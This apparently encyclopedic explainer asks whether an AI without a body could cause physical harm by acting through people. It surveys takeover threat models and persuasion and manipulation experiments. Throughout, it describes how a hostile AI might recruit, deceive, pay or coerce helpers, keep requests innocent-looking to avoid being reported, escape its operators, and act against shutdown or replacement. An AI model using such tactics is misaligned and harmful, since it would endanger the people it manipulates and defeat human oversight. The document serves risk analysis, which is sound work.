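# Whether an AI without a body could cause physical harm by acting through people

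## What does it mean for an AI to have no body?

Most artificial intelligence (AI) systems are programs running on computers in data centres. A chatbot takes in text and returns text. It has no hands, so it cannot push anyone, carry a weapon or open a valve. A common reply to fears about a hostile AI is that software, however intelligent, can only output data, which does nothing until a person or a machine acts on it. On this view, people can ignore a dangerous suggestion, and the owners of the computers can switch them off if the suggestions continue.

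The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, lists the missing body and the off switch among the standard technical objections to concerns about AI risk. The writer Ted Chiang, quoted in *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023), observed that the methods behind a champion Go-playing program were no use for physical tasks, and that a robot able to walk into a kitchen and scramble some eggs was still a long way off. In *Can't we just unplug it?*, a speaker invited by officials at the British Foreign Office to discuss AI recalls that one of their main questions was whether they could simply unplug a system that became too dangerous. Yampolskiy briefly answers the objection about the missing body by saying that a program with internet access can affect the world through hired help, digital currencies, connected devices or even DNA synthesis. He gives no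 evidence about how well any of these channels would work.

The objection contains two claims. The first, that a program's output has no effect until something outside the program acts on it, is nearly always true. The dispute is about the second, that people control this last step and will refuse or shut the program down in time.

### Basic terms

A malevolent AI pursues an aim harmful to people, whether that aim comes from built-in hostility, a human's instructions, or training that produced the wrong goal. An AI is misaligned when its goals or behaviour differ from what its developers intended. The two terms overlap only in part. For example, an AI that a terrorist group builds to kill people is malevolent even though it does what its developers intended. A chatbot that flatters users more than its company intended is misaligned, but it may be harmless.

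Yampolskiy (2015), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, judged that the hostile AI common in films, a machine that becomes self-aware and rebels, is probably the least likely path to a dangerous AI. A follow-up paper, *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016), ranked an AI that someone makes malevolent on purpose as the most dangerous type and the hardest to defend against. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Risk Repository*, a database of 1,725 risks drawn from 74 earlier frameworks, classify each risk by whether a human or an AI caused it, whether it was intentional, and when it was caused. They classify the kind of harm separately.

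Why an AI causes harm is a separate question from how its output leads to a physical injury. Suppose a message asks a courier to leave a parcel at a railway station. The van moves the parcel whether the AI behind the message hates people, follows a criminal's orders or learned a bad goal in training, and the steps from output to injury are the same in each case. The AI's starting position does differ. An AI that works for a criminal already has one willing helper and perhaps a bank account, but an AI whose aim no human shares has to find its helpers, so the "no body" objection is strongest in that case.

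An AI could form a harmful plan without anything like hatred. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe a system that ranks its options by expected value, meaning the average worth of the outcomes that would follow. If a person's help raises the chance of finishing a task, getting that help scores well, and harm to bystanders counts against it only if the scoring includes such harm. They add that this describes an idealised decision-maker. Testing is needed to find out whether a trained system behaves that way.

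Embodiment means having a machine body, such as a robot or a vehicle, that senses and moves in the physical world. An intermediary is a person or organisation whose physical act carries out part of an AI's plan, knowingly or not. An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to take actions over many steps, rather than only answering questions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes agents in its glossary as acting with little or no human oversight, and its examples of their actions include creating files, using websites and delegating tasks to other agents.

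Whether an AI has a body depends far more on the system around the trained model than on the model itself. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) write such a system as S = (M, H, E, U), where M is the model, H is the "harness" (the surrounding software that supplies tools, memory and passwords), E is the environment in which the actions take effect, and U is the user or institution that delegates authority. The same model can answer questions in a chat window one day and direct a laboratory instrument the next if somebody changes H and E. Saying that an AI has no body therefore describes its current connections, which its owner can change in an afternoon.

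### Four routes from software to physical effect

The most general way for an AI without a body to act physically is through people, who might drive, build, mix chemicals or shoot because of what it tells them. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) uses the word "effectors" for whatever a program could use to act on the outside world. His example is a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, that can exchange only text with the people guarding it. It might still gain effectors by persuading people to do what it wants or by taking over robotic equipment.

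An AI could act on the physical world without human hands through cyber-physical systems, which are physical equipment controlled by computers, such as a power grid or a chemical plant. It would need only access to the controls, either by permission or by breaking in. Permitted access is growing. In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic previewed a Model Hardware Standard, a common software layer through which AI agents could find and operate many kinds of programmable device. Zhu and Cai, who describe the standard, judge that robots and automated laboratories have shown they can work within set bounds but are still some way from running reliably and unattended in the open world. Sensors misread, parts wear out, and some physical damage, such as a broken flask, can't be undone.

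In the objection that an AI has no body, "body" means a robot. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson use the term "physical AI" for intelligent robots, drones and other systems that act directly on the physical world. A robot can hurt someone without an intermediary or a plan. *Embodied AI* (2025), a policy paper, gives the example of a malfunction during surgery that kills the patient. Bostrom distinguishes a "robot hazard", which comes from a machine's physical capabilities, from an "artificial intelligence hazard", which comes mainly from the program's cognitive sophistication rather than the equipment to which it "initially has access". The "no body" objection likewise describes only what an AI has at the start.

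Some information does harm without anyone carrying out a physical task. In fraud, for example, a convincing fake invoice can empty a bank account. The loss is financial, although people who lose their savings may also have to go without heating or medicine. Images on a screen can also injure people directly, because flickering light can set off seizures in people with photosensitive epilepsy. Bostrom recounts that in 1997 a Japanese cartoon showed an explosion with a strobe effect, and ambulances took 685 children to hospital, though there were no reports of lasting damage. Suicides in which chatbots played a part are a borderline case, because the harm happens through a person's actions, but that person is also the one who dies. According to the *2026 Singapore Consensus*, language models have sometimes confirmed and actively supported the harmful beliefs and plans of vulnerable users.

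An AI could also combine these routes. For example, it could phone a clerk and use a false story to get a password. The clerk wouldn't have physically moved anything, but the password might give the AI access to the controls of a pumping station.

### Five ways of getting a person to act

*How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists four ways an AI could get help from people: paying them, blackmailing them, tricking them or just asking. A fifth way is to use authority that people have already given it.

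Honest persuasion means asking someone to do something and giving reasons. For example, a health app shows a user a month of high blood-pressure readings, and the user goes to see a doctor. More broadly, persuasion is any communication that changes what someone believes or does. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) uses "rational persuasion" for the part in which the persuader is open about its goals, and this succeeds only if the evidence survives the listener's scrutiny. That restricts a malevolent AI, because few people will help with a massacre after hearing an accurate account of it, though some will, as many have in the past.

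Deception removes the restriction by hiding the aim. For example, a caller pretends to be a grandson in trouble, and the grandmother hands an envelope of cash to a stranger at the door. She does her part competently, but she would be horrified to learn what the plan was. Manipulation bypasses a person's judgement by deceiving them or exploiting their weaknesses. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) lists flattery, guilt-tripping and playing on fears among the manipulative techniques an AI assistant could use.

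An AI could also pay people to act for it, and they need not believe much to do the work. A householder can book a removal firm through an app without ever meeting the owner, and the crew carries the sofa because the payment went through. The crew need not share the customer's purpose or even know it. To hire people this way, an AI would need money and a working account, and for a harmful job it would probably also need to lie.

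Coercion means getting someone to act by threatening them, for example by emailing a man that private photographs will go to his employer unless he pays by Friday. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) explains that coercion, unlike manipulation, leaves the victim's reasoning intact but leaves him only one acceptable choice. He complies because he reasons correctly, which may make coercion more reliable. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) points out that coercion is also overt, while manipulation is covert. A victim who knows he is being threatened can go to the police. The same paper says that physical violence was beyond AI's abilities when it was written, but an AI doesn't need a body to threaten to publish photographs.

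An AI with delegated authority does not need to persuade anyone. A warehouse worker goes to whichever shelf the scheduling software assigns. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* describes drivers who followed satellite navigation into a harbour, and experiments in which people followed a robot's directions in an emergency after watching it navigate badly. The advice to ignore a dangerous output is weakest in these settings because it relies on a person weighing a suggestion and being free to reject it, whereas the worker is carrying out an instruction, at speed, from a system the employer chose. Sienicki and Sienicki note that human reviewers need information, competence, time and a practical ability to refuse, and that routine approval without these offers little protection.

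### Three scales of harm

Whether an AI without a body could "cause physical harm" depends a good deal on how much harm is meant. The harm could range from injury to one person or a few, through mass casualties, to human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future.

Arguments do not carry over from one scale to the next. A single message to a single person may be enough for an injury. Mass casualties call for many intermediaries, or a few with rare skills, or a grip on something large such as a water supply. Extinction is harder again. People live all over the world and depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees, so even a disaster that killed billions would leave survivors. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore break the path to extinction into steps that each need separate support: a hazardous process has real-world effects, the effects spread, attempts to stop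 them fail, a civilisation-wide catastrophe follows, and recovery fails too. They express the last part as a formula:

p(existential, via catastrophe) = p(catastrophe) × (1 − Q)

Q is the probability that humanity avoids every permanent endpoint after a catastrophe: extinction, permanent loss of human influence and, in their scheme, an irreversible collapse of civilisation. For illustration, suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% and Q is 95%. The chance of a catastrophe that leads to a permanent endpoint is then 0.10 × 0.05, or 0.5%. Someone could therefore be quite worried about an AI-driven disaster and still think extinction unlikely.

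The formula leaves out outcomes without a catastrophe, and Sienicki and Sienicki add a second term for those. People might hand over one decision after another until they had no practical way to take them back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with regaining control either extremely costly or impossible, and reports that experts disagree widely about how likely this is. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that enough disruption can make humans lose control even if no AI gains it. An AI with no body could then cause a loss of control by breaking what people use to run things, without running anything itself.

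### A body as one channel among several

In October 2026 Sienicki and Sienicki addressed the objection under the heading "AI Has No Body". They accept that some AI systems have no robotic body and that intelligence alone confers no physical, economic or political power. But they argue that little follows from this, because a body is one channel of influence alongside software interfaces, communication networks, organisations and human operators. A body can widen the range of actions available to an AI, but an AI can have serious effects without one. The physical consequences depend on which actions the AI's connections permit and what limits people have placed on those actions.

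They make a similar point about the off switch. Switching off a known machine is often practical and effective, they write, but it stops only one component, and the process may already have moved past it. If a person has already acted on an output, cutting the power does not undo the act.

This reply is sound but modest. It shows that lacking a body is a poor reason to call a system safe, but not that any particular system is dangerous. Sienicki and Sienicki say that the studies they cite, in which language models learned to call software tools, do not establish unrestricted autonomy or reliable control of critical infrastructure. The reply also helps the sceptic, because if connections are what matter, owners can make a system safer by cutting connections without changing the model. For example, a program with read-only access to a database cannot change the records.

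A program whose output is read by a person can bring about whatever that person is able to do and can be induced to do. An engineer can shorten the list of operations that a database connection permits, but there is no such list for a human reader.

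## How could an AI cause physical harm through people?

An AI could cause physical harm by sending messages that get people to do the physical work. It might hire a courier, deceive a technician or win over a government minister. Writers on AI risk have made this argument since the 2000s. In some versions the AI needs one helper and an extraordinary invention, while in others it needs a large workforce but little else beyond what an ordinary company could buy.

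### Plans that need one helper

Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, disputed the view that a very fast artificial mind would be harmless because it could act no faster than the people carrying out its orders. He asked readers to imagine a human civilisation shut in a box, able to affect the outside world only through very slow mechanical arms. The people inside would put all their ingenuity into using those arms to build faster ones.

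In Yudkowsky's example, an AI with an internet connection designs a set of molecules and orders them from a mail-order laboratory. It then pays, blackmails or tricks one person into receiving the parcel and mixing the contents as instructed. The mixture forms crude molecular machinery, which builds better machinery, and the AI no longer needs people to do physical work for it. Yudkowsky imagined that this might take about a week once the AI could design the molecules.

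Nearly all the difficulty in this plan is in getting the molecules to work. Machinery that could start in a beaker and go on to rebuild the world is still hypothetical, and if it failed, the helper would only have mixed a useless liquid. Yudkowsky presented the plan as a guess and said a faster thinker might find a better one. In the same chapter, he warned that each detail added to a forecast makes it less likely to come true, even though it often makes the story more believable.

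Nick Bostrom retold the plan in *Superintelligence* (2014) and argued that only some steps, such as designing the molecules, would need more than human ability. Finding a gullible internet user and persuading them to follow simple instructions would not, because people do this every day. Bostrom concluded that one compliant accomplice would probably be enough for an AI to get through the secret stage of a takeover.

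The book also treats persuasion as one of several interchangeable skills. An AI that can't persuade someone to help might earn money online and pay for help, or break into an automated laboratory and work without people. This makes the argument hard to refute by ruling out any one route, although the routes share some weaknesses, such as the risk that somebody notices.

### Plans that need many people

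The physicist Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) opens with a story about a larger operation, in which a company team secretly runs an AI called Prometheus. The AI earns money first from small online jobs, then from films, technology companies and news media, and the team eventually gains political power. Front companies hide the AI's role. Much of the physical work in the story is ordinary employment, so it doesn't depend on gullible people or an improbable laboratory result.

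But Prometheus starts out with human allies who can sign leases, open bank accounts and attend meetings. An AI whose aim nobody shared would have to get that help another way, probably by deceit. Tegmark considers this harder case later in the book, where he describes how Prometheus might escape from the team, for instance by exploiting the grief of a member whose wife has died.

Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, asked how many AIs there might be if they could do whatever a person working remotely can do, without having to be cleverer than people. On his figures, training such a system takes about 10³⁰ calculations, and running one copy takes about 10¹⁴ per second. The calculations used for training would therefore be enough to run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or roughly 300 million years. This means the computers that trained the system could run some 300 million copies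 for a year, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

Karnofsky compares a large population of AIs without bodies to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet who try to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He argues that if the humans would be alarming, so are the AIs. In an appendix he calls speculative, he describes how the AIs could recruit human allies through deception, threats or sincere promises of good treatment later. The allies could rent servers and acquire property in their own names, making it hard for the authorities to see that an AI is behind them.

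The arithmetic gives only the number of planners, though. Three hundred million remote workers could write to every adult on Earth, but they couldn't lift or carry anything. Karnofsky also assumes that the AIs work together against humanity, and sets aside the question of why they would. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a reply to the essay, tentatively objects that it seems to leave out the likely geopolitics and general messiness of the world at the time.

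*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that until robots are as dexterous and as common as people, a rogue AI would have to rely on humans to act in the physical world. It could pay individuals or companies to complete tasks, or it could influence leaders. Influencing a leader means persuading fewer people, because subordinates carry out the leader's decisions without ever hearing from the AI. The paper gives the example of a dictator who does what the AI wants in return for technological or political advantages. The dictator need not be gullible, since he gets something he values, and thousands of people may then act on his orders.

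Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), written with Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that Yudkowsky founded. In the book's story, an AI gets money and many human helpers over the internet before it has machinery of its own. The AI in the 2008 chapter had only one helper.

Geoffrey Hinton's wording of the idea is probably the best known. Hinton, who shared the Turing Award for work on neural networks, left Google in May 2023 and began to warn publicly about AI. Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* reports his remarks at a conference that month. Hinton said that if AIs are much smarter than people, they will be very good at manipulating people, so even AIs that cannot pull levers "can certainly get us to pull levers". He added that someone who can manipulate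 people can invade a building in Washington without going there, apparently referring to the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. The comparison is a fair illustration of causing harm from a distance, but a politician who addresses a crowd in Washington has years of fame and a large following, which a newly built AI lacks.

### The argument in five premises

These authors differ over how clever the AI is and how many people it needs, but their reasoning has much the same structure:

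1. People produce most large physical effects, and they do it by following messages such as orders, contracts and requests.
2. An AI can send messages of these kinds.
3. Enough of the people who receive the messages will comply.
4. The AI can divide the acts that its plan requires among those people.
5. Nobody will stop the plan in time.

Premise 1 is an observation. Almost everything large that people build or destroy, including in wars, involves some people giving instructions and others carrying them out. When a minister orders a dam, for example, the ministry hires builders, and a foreman tells a driver where to tip the concrete. Machines have replaced many manual workers, but somebody still has to tell the machine operators what to do.

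Premise 2 is also an observation, since AI agents already write emails, hold phone conversations and place orders. A message from an AI may lack the authority of the same words from a general or an employer, but that affects whether anyone obeys it, which premise 3 covers.

Premise 3 is part observation and part forecast. Successful frauds show that some people do what strangers ask of them in a message. The forecast is that enough people would do what a particular plan requires, and a plan may need one person or ten thousand.

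Premise 4 is a forecast. For it to hold, the AI must divide a job into tasks, find people with the right skills, tools and access, and make the tasks fit together even if nobody doing them knows their purpose. The premise is less likely to hold because some skills can't be taught in words and large projects are hard to keep secret.

Premise 5 is a forecast about the defenders, who would have AI systems of their own. Bengio and colleagues doubt that friendly AIs would be enough, because some attacks are much quicker to launch than to counter. In an epidemic, for example, a friendly AI might design a vaccine quickly, but testing, manufacturing and delivering it could still take months or years.

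Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives another reason to expect that such a plan would be hard to stop. He writes that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread. Unlike an ordinary accident, an AI that seeks power would be working against the people who tried to contain it. It might still fail, as human criminals and hostile states often do when they resist attempts to stop them.

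Yudkowsky and Bengio offer a more general argument that could support all the forecasts. People can't predict the moves of a chess program that is far better than any human, but they can predict that it will win. The two suggest that people may likewise have good reason to think a superintelligence would defeat them, even if they can't say how.

The chess analogy assumes that the AI has enough pieces. Even a perfect player with only a king and a knight cannot checkmate a beginner's lone king. Sceptics about bodiless AI claim that words and software are likewise too little to win with, and the analogy can't settle whether they are right. Unlike a chessboard, the real world also has moves that nobody has discovered yet. A superintelligence might find some that let it win, but this possibility isn't evidence that such moves exist.

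None of the five premises concerns motive, and Yudkowsky calls it a fallacy to conclude that an AI will do something just because it could.

### From one harmful act to a whole plan

The premises support both a weak conclusion, that an AI without a body could cause some physical harm through people, and a much stronger one, that it could cause a catastrophe through them.

The weak conclusion needs only premises 1 to 3, with "enough" meaning one person. If people act on messages, an AI can send messages, and one person complies with a harmful message, then somebody may get hurt. The AI doesn't have to divide any work among people. The harm does depend on nobody stopping that person, but an AI that writes to thousands of people could still cause harm if most of them were stopped.

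The strong conclusion needs all five premises. Here it is easy to make a logical slip, because "an AI can get someone to do something" sounds close to "an AI can get done everything that its plan needs". Let C(x, a) mean that the AI can get person x to carry out act a. The weak conclusion needs this to be true of at least one person and one harmful act:

∃x ∃a C(x, a)

The strong conclusion needs it to be true of every act in some plan P that would cause a catastrophe:

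∀a ∈ P, ∃x C(x, a)

The second formula doesn't follow from the first. A pensioner who buys gift cards for a fraudster shows that a stranger can get someone to do something, but this is no evidence that the stranger could get an engineer to open the gates of a dam. Even the second formula is too weak, because it treats the acts one at a time. The plan may need the same engineer in two places at once, or the arrest of one helper may frighten off the others.

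An AI can be far more likely to cause harm when it needs only one of many people to comply than when it needs to fill every role in a plan. As a made-up example, suppose one person in a thousand will follow a harmful request, and each decides independently. The chance that at least one of n people complies is 1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ, or more than 99% for 5,000 people. Now suppose a plan has 20 essential roles and the AI has an independent 90% chance of filling each. Its chance of filling all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so it would probably fail despite being far more persuasive than in the first case.

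An AI could improve its odds by asking someone else whenever a person refuses. But each failed attempt may reveal part of the plan, as Bengio and colleagues point out. Suppose the AI needs to fill 20 roles and one person in five agrees. It then has to approach about 100 people, and about 80 of them refuse. If each person who refuses has a 2% chance of alerting the authorities, the chance that none of them does is 0.98⁸⁰, or about 20%. If the request looks so ordinary that only one in a thousand of those who refuse reports it, the chance rises to about 92%. In this example, making the request look innocent helps the AI more than making it persuasive, because people who refuse are less likely to report it.

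Bengio and colleagues suggest subtler ways an AI could limit leaks. It could build up trust long before asking for anything, or nudge a person who is already choosing between two actions towards the one that suits it. They also note that an AI that expects its developers to shut it down or replace it might act despite poor odds. Even a failed attempt at a catastrophe could kill people.

Carlsmith separates limited from total harm in his argument, which has six premises about the period up to 2070. Persuasion is one of the tasks at which the advanced AI systems he considers might outperform the best humans. His fourth premise is that some systems will seek power in unintended ways with a high impact, such as more than $1 trillion in total damage. His fifth is that this power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost its power.

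Carlsmith estimates the probability of each premise assuming the earlier ones are true, so multiplying the six figures gives the probability that all of them are true. He put this at about 5% in April 2021 and raised it to more than 10% in May 2022. He calls these personal estimates highly unstable. The structure matters more here than the figures, because a reader can accept the trillion dollars of damage and still reject the takeover.

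One thing that narrows the gap is that some people already control something dangerous. The pilot of a full airliner could kill hundreds without help, so an AI that found the right pilot would not need to divide the task among several people. Harm on that scale falls between the weak conclusion and the strong one, and the main difficulty is getting that particular person to comply.

The other is that the AI needs only one plan to work. Even if each plan is unlikely to succeed, the chance that at least one does may be considerable. Bostrom relies on this when he says that a scenario devised by humans sets only a lower bound on what a superintelligence could achieve. But a scenario sets a lower bound only if it would work, and having many doubtful plans helps less when they share a weakness. For example, if the authorities are good at spotting an AI that recruits people, they may stop every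 plan that depends on recruiting.

### Superhuman persuasion, or money and a cover story

Premise 3 could be true because an AI might persuade people to do things they would normally refuse, or because it might ask only for things that people already do for money.

Hinton's remark about levers belongs to the persuasion version, since he assumes AIs much smarter than people. Bengio and colleagues compare such an AI to an intelligent adult who talks a child into something bad for the child, and to the programs that found Go strategies the best human players had not imagined. If AI persuasion became that strong, premise 3 would hold for almost any plan. Premise 5 would also be easier to satisfy, because the AI could win over the people who were supposed to stop it.

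Neither comparison shows that such an ability is possible. A child usually knows less than an adult and has been brought up to obey, while an adult who is suspicious of an AI can wait a day and ask a friend. A Go player has to answer every move, but a person talking to an AI can end the conversation. AI systems have become highly persuasive in experiments, but getting people to help with a massacre is much harder than changing their opinions or raising donations.

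An AI that hired people under a cover story would not need superhuman skill at manipulation, because the workers need not know what the job is for. It would have to write convincing messages and pay its bills. It could get the money by trading, online work or theft, and Bengio and colleagues mention breaking into cryptocurrency wallets. A commenter in *Superintelligence 8 cognitive superpowers*, an online reading group on Bostrom's book, suggested that an AI trying to get human researchers to help it become more capable could probably rely on plenty of money and human-level social skill instead of superhuman manipulation.

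Helpers are also less likely to expose the plan if they don't know about it. Members of a human conspiracy can betray each other because each knows what the others are doing, but a driver who believes he is delivering pool chemicals doesn't know there is anything to report.

However, the cover story works only while each job looks innocent on its own, and a harmful plan usually requires someone or something to combine the deliveries, notice when a part doesn't fit, and carry out the harmful act. A person doing this will often be able to recognize what it is. The AI then needs a helper who is willing to do harm, a machine that can do the job instead, or a lie good enough to fool someone who can see the evidence.

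Yudkowsky's plan avoids this problem by giving the helper only a small final job, mixing some liquids. The helper has no reason to suspect anything, but only because the molecules do everything else. With ordinary technology, the AI would need more people or more skilled ones, and each of them would be another chance for the plan to fail.

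## How well can AI systems persuade people to act?

An AI could cause harm through people only if enough of them did what its messages asked. Researchers test this by having chatbots talk to participants, who are usually paid, and recording what the participants then believe or agree to do. In typed conversations, AI systems now change opinions more than champion debaters do and raise more money than professional fundraisers do. But the researchers have asked only for small things, such as a signature, part of a £1 bonus or the installation of a harmless app.

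### Contests with human persuaders

Researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute compared the persuasiveness of AI systems with that of increasingly skilled humans. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people across four experiments. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, and then rated the proposal again. Participants did not know whether they were talking to an AI or a human, and the conversation typically lasted 14 minutes.

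People sometimes change their answers because somebody asks twice, or because a pleasant chat has put them in an agreeable mood. To allow for this, a control group chatted with ChatGPT about a neutral, non-political topic. A persuader's effect is the difference in final ratings between the people they talked to and the control group, after adjusting for the first rating and the issue. For example, if the control group ended at 50 and a group with the same starting views ended at 58, the effect would be 8 points.

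| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and could win a £1,000 prize. The AI systems still did better on every issue. Their average effect was about 13 points, which no individual human matched in the main analysis. Among participants who began by opposing a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human.

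The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI's averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once. Forty-three of the debaters came back for about eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but the AI still led them by 4.1 points. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and made it wait about 92 seconds before each reply, its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than 2 points either way.

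Hackenburg and colleagues think the extra words matter because they contain more factual claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average effect. The number of accurate claims predicted the effect less well. Participants could barely tell when their partner was making things up.

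*Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment in which an AI argued people out of conspiracy beliefs, supports part of this explanation. The AI became much less persuasive when the researchers stopped it from using facts. But when they roughly halved the length of its messages, which cut the number of claims by about a third, they detected no loss of persuasiveness. Perhaps a few good facts account for most of the persuasion on a topic like this, or perhaps the cut was too small to matter. By comparison, the restricted AI in the contest with debaters lost two-thirds of its claims and also had to reply slowly.

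An AI that recruits people often won't have this advantage, because someone like a courier may read only three lines on a phone, not 37 claims. Even so, the restricted AI was as persuasive as coached debating champions, and software can hold far more conversations at once than a person can.

### From opinions to actions

In the fourth experiment, either an AI or a canvasser tried to persuade participants to give Save the Children some or all of a £1 bonus. The canvassers came from a British firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a control group, people who talked to the canvassers gave about 7 pence more on average, and people who talked to an AI gave about 21 pence more. The AI's lead came more from larger gifts than from extra donors. The share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers.

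In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI could persuade people to sign real petitions. They assigned each of 14,779 British adults one of eight petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. An AI then tried to persuade them in a conversation that lasted about seven minutes. Signing required going to a separate website, entering a name and email address, and agreeing to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition. Compared with a chat on a neutral topic, the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second.

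In the first study, participants could also raise extra money for the organisation through a tedious task, clicking on the screen up to 100 times. Talking with the AI added only 2.3 clicks on average, and the effect was not statistically significant when the researchers excluded one of the eight petitions. This weakly suggests that people whom an AI can persuade to sign a petition may not be willing to do tedious work at its request.

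The researchers found no sign that the conversations that changed opinions most also produced the most signatures. Across the first study's 15 combinations of AI model and conversation style, the correlation between effects on opinion and effects on signing was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Across the second study's eight persuasion strategies, it was 0.18. With so few data points, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate relationship. But supplying information about the issue, one of the best strategies for changing opinions, was the worst of the eight for getting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that let the AI combine all the techniques.

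This gap limits what we can learn from the contests with debaters about an AI that needs helpers. A technician might come to agree that a dam harms the river and still refuse to operate its gates. People can also carry out a task without changing their minds about anything.

Hackenburg and colleagues also compared participants who supported the petition's cause from the start with those who did not. The AI changed opinions mainly among those who did not, but it increased signing mainly among those who did. This matches the distinction in politics between converting opponents and mobilising sympathisers (getting people to act on views they already hold). The comparison of the two groups was exploratory, so it needs repeating.

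If the pattern holds for more serious acts, it helps a malevolent AI most when many different people could carry out the plan. The AI could look for someone who already wants to attack a particular group, and wouldn't need to convert anyone. But if the plan requires the engineer on duty at a certain power station, that engineer may not be sympathetic. The AI would then have to convert the engineer, or pretend that the request serves a cause the engineer supports.

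The effects also fade. In September 2026, the researchers recontacted participants from the contests with debaters and canvassers. Five to ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the charity experiment, they offered people a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later and detected no remaining effect on donations. Fading matters little for a single act done within the hour, but in a plan that takes a year, the AI would have to keep persuading its helpers unless they had another reason to stay, such as wages.

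### Manipulation and trust

A malevolent AI could manipulate people instead of arguing honestly. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* describes nine studies that Google DeepMind researchers ran with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India to test whether manipulation works better than honest argument. They gave the company's Gemini 3 Pro model a hidden goal, such as steering people towards a risky investment fund. In one condition, they told it to use manipulative techniques, including appeals to guilt and false promises. In another, they told it to pursue the same goal without deceiving anyone. A control group read cards that favoured one side.

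In the conversations about public policy, the model used manipulative techniques in 30.3% of its replies when told to and 8.8% when not, but it was usually about as successful either way. Appeals to fear or guilt were associated with smaller changes in belief and behaviour, while attempts to make people distrust their surroundings were associated with larger changes in belief. These correlations don't show what caused the differences. The model may, for example, have turned to guilt when a conversation was already going badly.

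The results varied by topic. People who had discussed investments with the AI were more likely than the card readers to stake a small bonus on the strategy they had chosen. In the health studies, participants chose between two invented food supplements, one of them stronger but with a higher risk of side effects. The manipulative version of the AI changed more people's preferences than the cards did, but the researchers found no significant difference in how many gave up part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. This is about as close as the experiments came to asking people to take a physical risk, and no participant actually received a supplement.

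All of these conversations took minutes. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, studied longer ones to investigate romance scams, in which a fraudster spends weeks befriending a victim online and then steers them into a fake investment. Twenty-two volunteers texted two partners every day for seven days, believing both were human. One was an AI that waited before answering, made small typing errors and went offline at night.

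By the end of the week, the volunteers trusted the AI more than the human and had sent it 70–80% of their messages. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, and about 46% did so for the AI, compared with 18% for the human. Some volunteers had wondered during the week whether their partner was an AI, but simple excuses satisfied nearly all of them.

The study had 22 volunteers, so those percentages represent about ten people compared with four. The two partners also recommended different apps under different pretexts, and a productivity app may appeal to more people than a puzzle game. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, who may have been less committed than professional scammers. The volunteers had agreed to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, so the experiment left out the stage at which many targets of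 a real scam stop replying.

The same researchers interviewed 145 people who had worked inside scam operations. In one compound they examined closely, 87% of the staff did the early work of finding victims and winning their trust, and language models were already taking over some of it. Interviewees said low-level workers had to pass victims to senior managers, who took the money themselves. So scam operators, who have a strong commercial interest in AI persuasion, did not yet trust an AI to ask for the money.

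A week is also short compared with the months or years that some people spend talking to a chatbot, and a few have come to harm after such relationships. The app experiment suggests that an attentive AI can build trust and then use that trust to make a request, but it doesn't show how much larger the request could become after a year.

### Getting people to listen

Participants in most of these experiments had signed up for a conversation and were paid for it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, came closer to ordinary use by giving 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had the ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

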